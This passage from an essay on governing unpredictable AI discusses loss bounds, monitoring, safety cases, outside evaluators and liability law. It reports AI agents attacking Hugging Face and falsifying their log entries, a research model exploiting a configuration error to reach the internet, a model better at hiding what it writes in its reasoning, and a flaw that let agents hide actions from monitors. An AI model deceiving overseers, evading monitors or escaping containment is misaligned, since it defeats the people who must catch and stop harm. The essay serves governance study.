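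### Limits that need no forecast

Suppose the customer-support assistant can issue refunds only through such a server. The server pays at most £50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, and staff check the account every six hours. The most the assistant can give away before someone looks is 50 × 20 × 6 = £6,000. In general,

$$\text{loss} \le c\,r\,t,$$

where $c$ is the most that one action can cost, $r$ is the largest number of actions per hour and $t$ is the number of hours until someone stops the system. If staff can cancel refunds for a day after payment, they may get most of the money back.

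The formula doesn't include a probability of failure, so nobody has to estimate one from tests. It also doesn't depend on which customers get the refunds or why. It holds whether the model makes mistakes at random or gives away as much as it can, provided the model cannot change the server's settings.

People still have to foresee the ways a system can act. The £6,000 covers only refunds, but the assistant could also reveal a customer's address. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which will miss whatever its author didn't think of. To write the permitted list, the author only has to know what the assistant needs to do its job.

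Policy matters most where the bound or reversal fails. The bound is useless if a single action can do unlimited harm, or if nobody recognises the harm and $t$ has no limit. Reversal fails when, for example, a secret has been published, since nobody can make people forget it.

### Whether to build unpredictable systems

Yampolskiy draws the strictest conclusion from unpredictability, that people should not build superintelligence at all. A rule against every system whose behaviour people can't fully predict would also forbid chess programs. The position is stronger if it covers only systems for which $c$ or $t$ has no known limit. A system that could get past any outside restriction, or hide what it was doing until the damage was permanent, would invalidate the last column of the table as well as the middle one. Whether a particular system could do this depends on its abilities and surroundings,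 and doesn't follow from its unpredictability.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals people intend, because something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds.

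Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is a weak basis for predicting particular abilities, because an ability can appear suddenly while perplexity improves smoothly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

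### Prediction before alignment

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, because people can't know that a system is aligned without knowing what sort of outcomes it will bring about. One reply is that people don't need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as long as they know it plays to win.

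They answer that people would need to know the system's goal, which they say could mean three things. It could be a summary of what the system tends to do, but then knowing the goal requires the prediction it was supposed to replace. It could be something the system learned in training, but a robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to seek red floors, and may start painting the ground if it gets some paint. It could also be something engineers wrote into the system directly, but nobody knows how to do that for the systems that currently look most promising.

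They also suspect that the prediction problem has no solution. Their argument, in outline, is this:

1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether a system will do harm has to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system could apply any such method to itself.
4. It would then know the result in advance, which contradicts the first premise. So there is no such method.

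Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that this rules out only certainty. A person can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that she won't have ice cream for dinner. They also describe two other ways around the problem but find neither promising. Developers might build a system that cannot run the method on itself, or find a method that is more complex than the system without being intelligent.

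The argument also does not apply when the result does not depend on deliberation. The support assistant could work out with certainty that it will not pay out £500, because the server would refuse the payment, and still deliberate freely about whether to try. So the argument affects only guarantees that depend on what the system decides.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about probabilistic prediction rest partly on the good regulator theorem of the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. In its popular form, the theorem is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that a program able to control an advanced AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so might be just as dangerous. But a model can leave out nearly all of a system's detail. A fuse responds only to whether the current is too high, yet it can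 prevent many fires however complex the wiring is.

If no solution exists, they want safety researchers to work on preventing artificial general intelligence, which would mean identifying dangerous research and finding a way to suppress it. They discuss legal limits on the power of personal computers, surveillance, and hardware that blocks certain programs, much as some DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. They admit that none of these options is appealing, and they don't want alignment research to stop. Their case for political action is strongest where no outside limit would hold, as is Yampolskiy's.

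### Only systems that someone can verify

Another policy would allow only systems that developers can prove safe. This would deal well with undecidability and unknown inputs, since a proof can cover every input. It would be least reliable if there were configurational laws, because the proof would assume that the hardware follows its specification.

Requiring proof that a model is harmless would currently amount to a ban on large language models. The best proofs cover only tiny networks or single layers, and someone would also have to define harm precisely enough to prove its absence. A more practical policy would require verification of the software around the model, such as the payment server or a counter that ends the run at a set limit. Developers could then use an unverified model wherever the verified software kept the harm acceptable. This would work better for refunds than for chemistry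 advice, where the harm may lie in the meaning of the text.

### Early action and rules that change

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, propose governing AI as a complex system, which has many interacting parts, feedback loops and failures that spread. They count sudden new abilities as emergence and compare them to water freezing. Their advice doesn't require strong emergence, because they want regulators to act without waiting for complete information, whatever the reason it is missing.

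Restricting AI systems early can be compared to closing borders early in a pandemic, which helps far more than closing them later with better data. Suppose a fault affects ten systems and the number doubles every day. After ten days it affects 10,240. If a restriction costs the same amount each day, imposing it ten days earlier adds only ten days' cost. Regulators might therefore tighten a standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, without waiting for the final report.

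This calculation depends on the harm spreading. For a faulty model on one isolated computer, an early ban may do much more harm than waiting. Kolt and colleagues recognise this and treat the number of connections between an AI system and other systems as a central consideration. But they leave the question of how much evidence should be enough in particular settings to later work.

They also want rules that adapt to new information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, calls its AI risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. Flexible rules are also easy to abolish. In January 2025, for instance, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

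*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the structure of the problem is not new, because people have long had to govern ecosystems, economies and public health. That experience is useful for most of the entries in the table. But revising a rule after each failure helps little if the first failure is irreversible, so adaptive rules need to be combined with outside limits on what an untried system can do.

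### Stages and thresholds

Some of these ideas are now company practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company doesn't assume that the model is aligned. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside isolated environments that teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape from.

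Limited use has already revealed failures that tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways when a limited number of employees used it. The existing evaluations did not cover this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added monitoring of whole series of actions before restoring limited access. This approach does not require developers to predict failures, but it works only if the people using the model can survive them.

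OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability thresholds to set the safeguards a model needs. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

Since measurements of ability are uncertain, a cautious developer will act before a model's measured ability reaches the threshold. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it decided that the model might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring without waiting for a firm answer. When it released the model almost four weeks later, on 3 September, it reported that the model had reached the threshold. Acting early can help only if testers are measuring the right ability.

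### Watching actions and reasoning

Monitoring shortens $t$, the time before someone stops a harmful run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

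Under this rule, a run stops unless someone can clear it, so uncertainty leads to a pause. Pausing within an hour might have been soon enough in July 2026, when the agents' attack on Hugging Face took hours to escalate. It would be too late for an agent that could publish a secret in one step.

False alarms could also wear the staff out. Suppose ten runs in a million are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one harmless run in 10,000. With a million runs a day, staff would receive an alert about every 13 minutes, and only one in 12 would be real. Monitoring also takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

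Written reasoning is valuable evidence because a model may state its plan before it acts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

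OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The company takes this as evidence of better alignment, which it may be, but the monitor could also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often, a monitor that caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's would produce the same result. To tell the difference, researchers would need to measure how much the monitor misses for each model, for example by planting known misbehaviour.

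This problem was still open at the end of November. Altman and Brockman wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and proposed requiring developers to show that a model can be monitored before they pass the first threshold.

### Arguing for safety before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed the method from older safety-critical industries. OpenAI has begun to extend it to training.

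A safety case for training must rest mainly on the model's surroundings, because developers do not yet know what the model will be able to do. They might argue that a training run cannot affect the outside world because the computers have no route to the internet, a monitor would detect any attempt to find one, and staff could stop the run in time. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. If one configuration error can disable all three, the true rate may be closer to one in 100.

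The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that OpenAI issued on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The guidelines call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. Such records would have helped METR after the July attack, when some agents had falsified their entries. Under the guidelines, automated graders should also not see a model's written reasoning, because rewarding or punishing it could teach the model to hide its plans.

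OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that "emergent complexity at each new level" makes it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation. Emergence here means abilities that weren't forecast, which is a good reason to retest the safeguards at each level but no reason to think a company couldn't show that a cable was unplugged. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the plan would be enough, but he thinks a full version would be far better than what existed in September. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027.

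### Outsiders inside the companies

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. Outside evaluators can check it, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they often see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The July attack happened much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. The risk also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

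Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its conclusions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises them source code, training data and models at intermediate stages, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

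Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four choices are good but that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Anthropic's arrangements have limits too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that when METR reviewed how fast the company was progressing, in a project separate from the new one, Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates.

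Even restricted access can be useful. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified this.

### The pauses of July to September

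After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It let each kind of work resume once it judged it safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of agents searched the new defences for flaws and the company fixed those they found. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but the company said this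 was unrelated to any safety incident, according to TechCrunch.

The pauses show that a developer can stop and repair a system without having foreseen what would go wrong. But they came after failures, and the September failure happened despite the repairs made after the July one. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume. Altman and Brockman complain that pausing put the company at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Their complaint is an argument for common rules about when to stop and who decides when to restart.

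### What the law expects people to foresee

Many legal rules depend on what can be foreseen. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to keep reviewing them throughout the system's life, using evidence from its use. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures to such risks, mainly for released models but sometimes for internal ones that might circumvent oversight.

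Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely leaves out the unpredictable way failures spread through connected systems. The criticism is fair if "foreseeable" means that someone could have described the particular failure, but courts often require less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a developer might not foresee a message board with 1,200 agents but could foresee that agents with hacking skills might break into something.

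The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, relies less on foresight. It covers software, and an injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, the directive protects only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its losses.

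The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states can restrict it. A developer might use this defence by arguing that a model's behaviour was emergent.

A developer's excuse that a failure was unpredictable would be strongest if the failure came from a true configurational law that no physicist had ever observed. Even a perfect analysis of the weights would have missed it, and punishing the developer would not teach anyone to be more careful. A developer could make a similar plea about a weakly emergent failure that appears for only one prompt in $10^{50}$, since existing methods might not have found it. A court would presumably consider what experts could have discovered with the methods of the time, so the distinction between strong and weak emergence would not decide the case. If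 developers have to pay for harms that nobody could have discovered, they may also struggle to insure against them and may hold back useful products.

On the other side, developers know their models will sometimes surprise them, and they choose where to use the models and what permissions to give them. They can test and limit the models and insure against harm, while a stranger whom the system harms usually can't. Excusing companies for what they didn't know would also favour those that looked less closely at their own systems. The directive reduces this danger because its standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the company had it.

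California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, also concerns decisions made by people at the company, the kind of decisions Daria Kim thinks lawyers should examine. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on those claims, but calling the agents' behaviour emergent would not answer them.

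The word alone should therefore not excuse anyone. A developer would need to show that experts could not have found the fault and, where the law requires care, that reasonable limits were in place anyway. The excuse would also soon stop being plausible. OpenAI's agents had improvised a message board in May, so when they built another in July, the company could hardly claim that nobody could have known they might.
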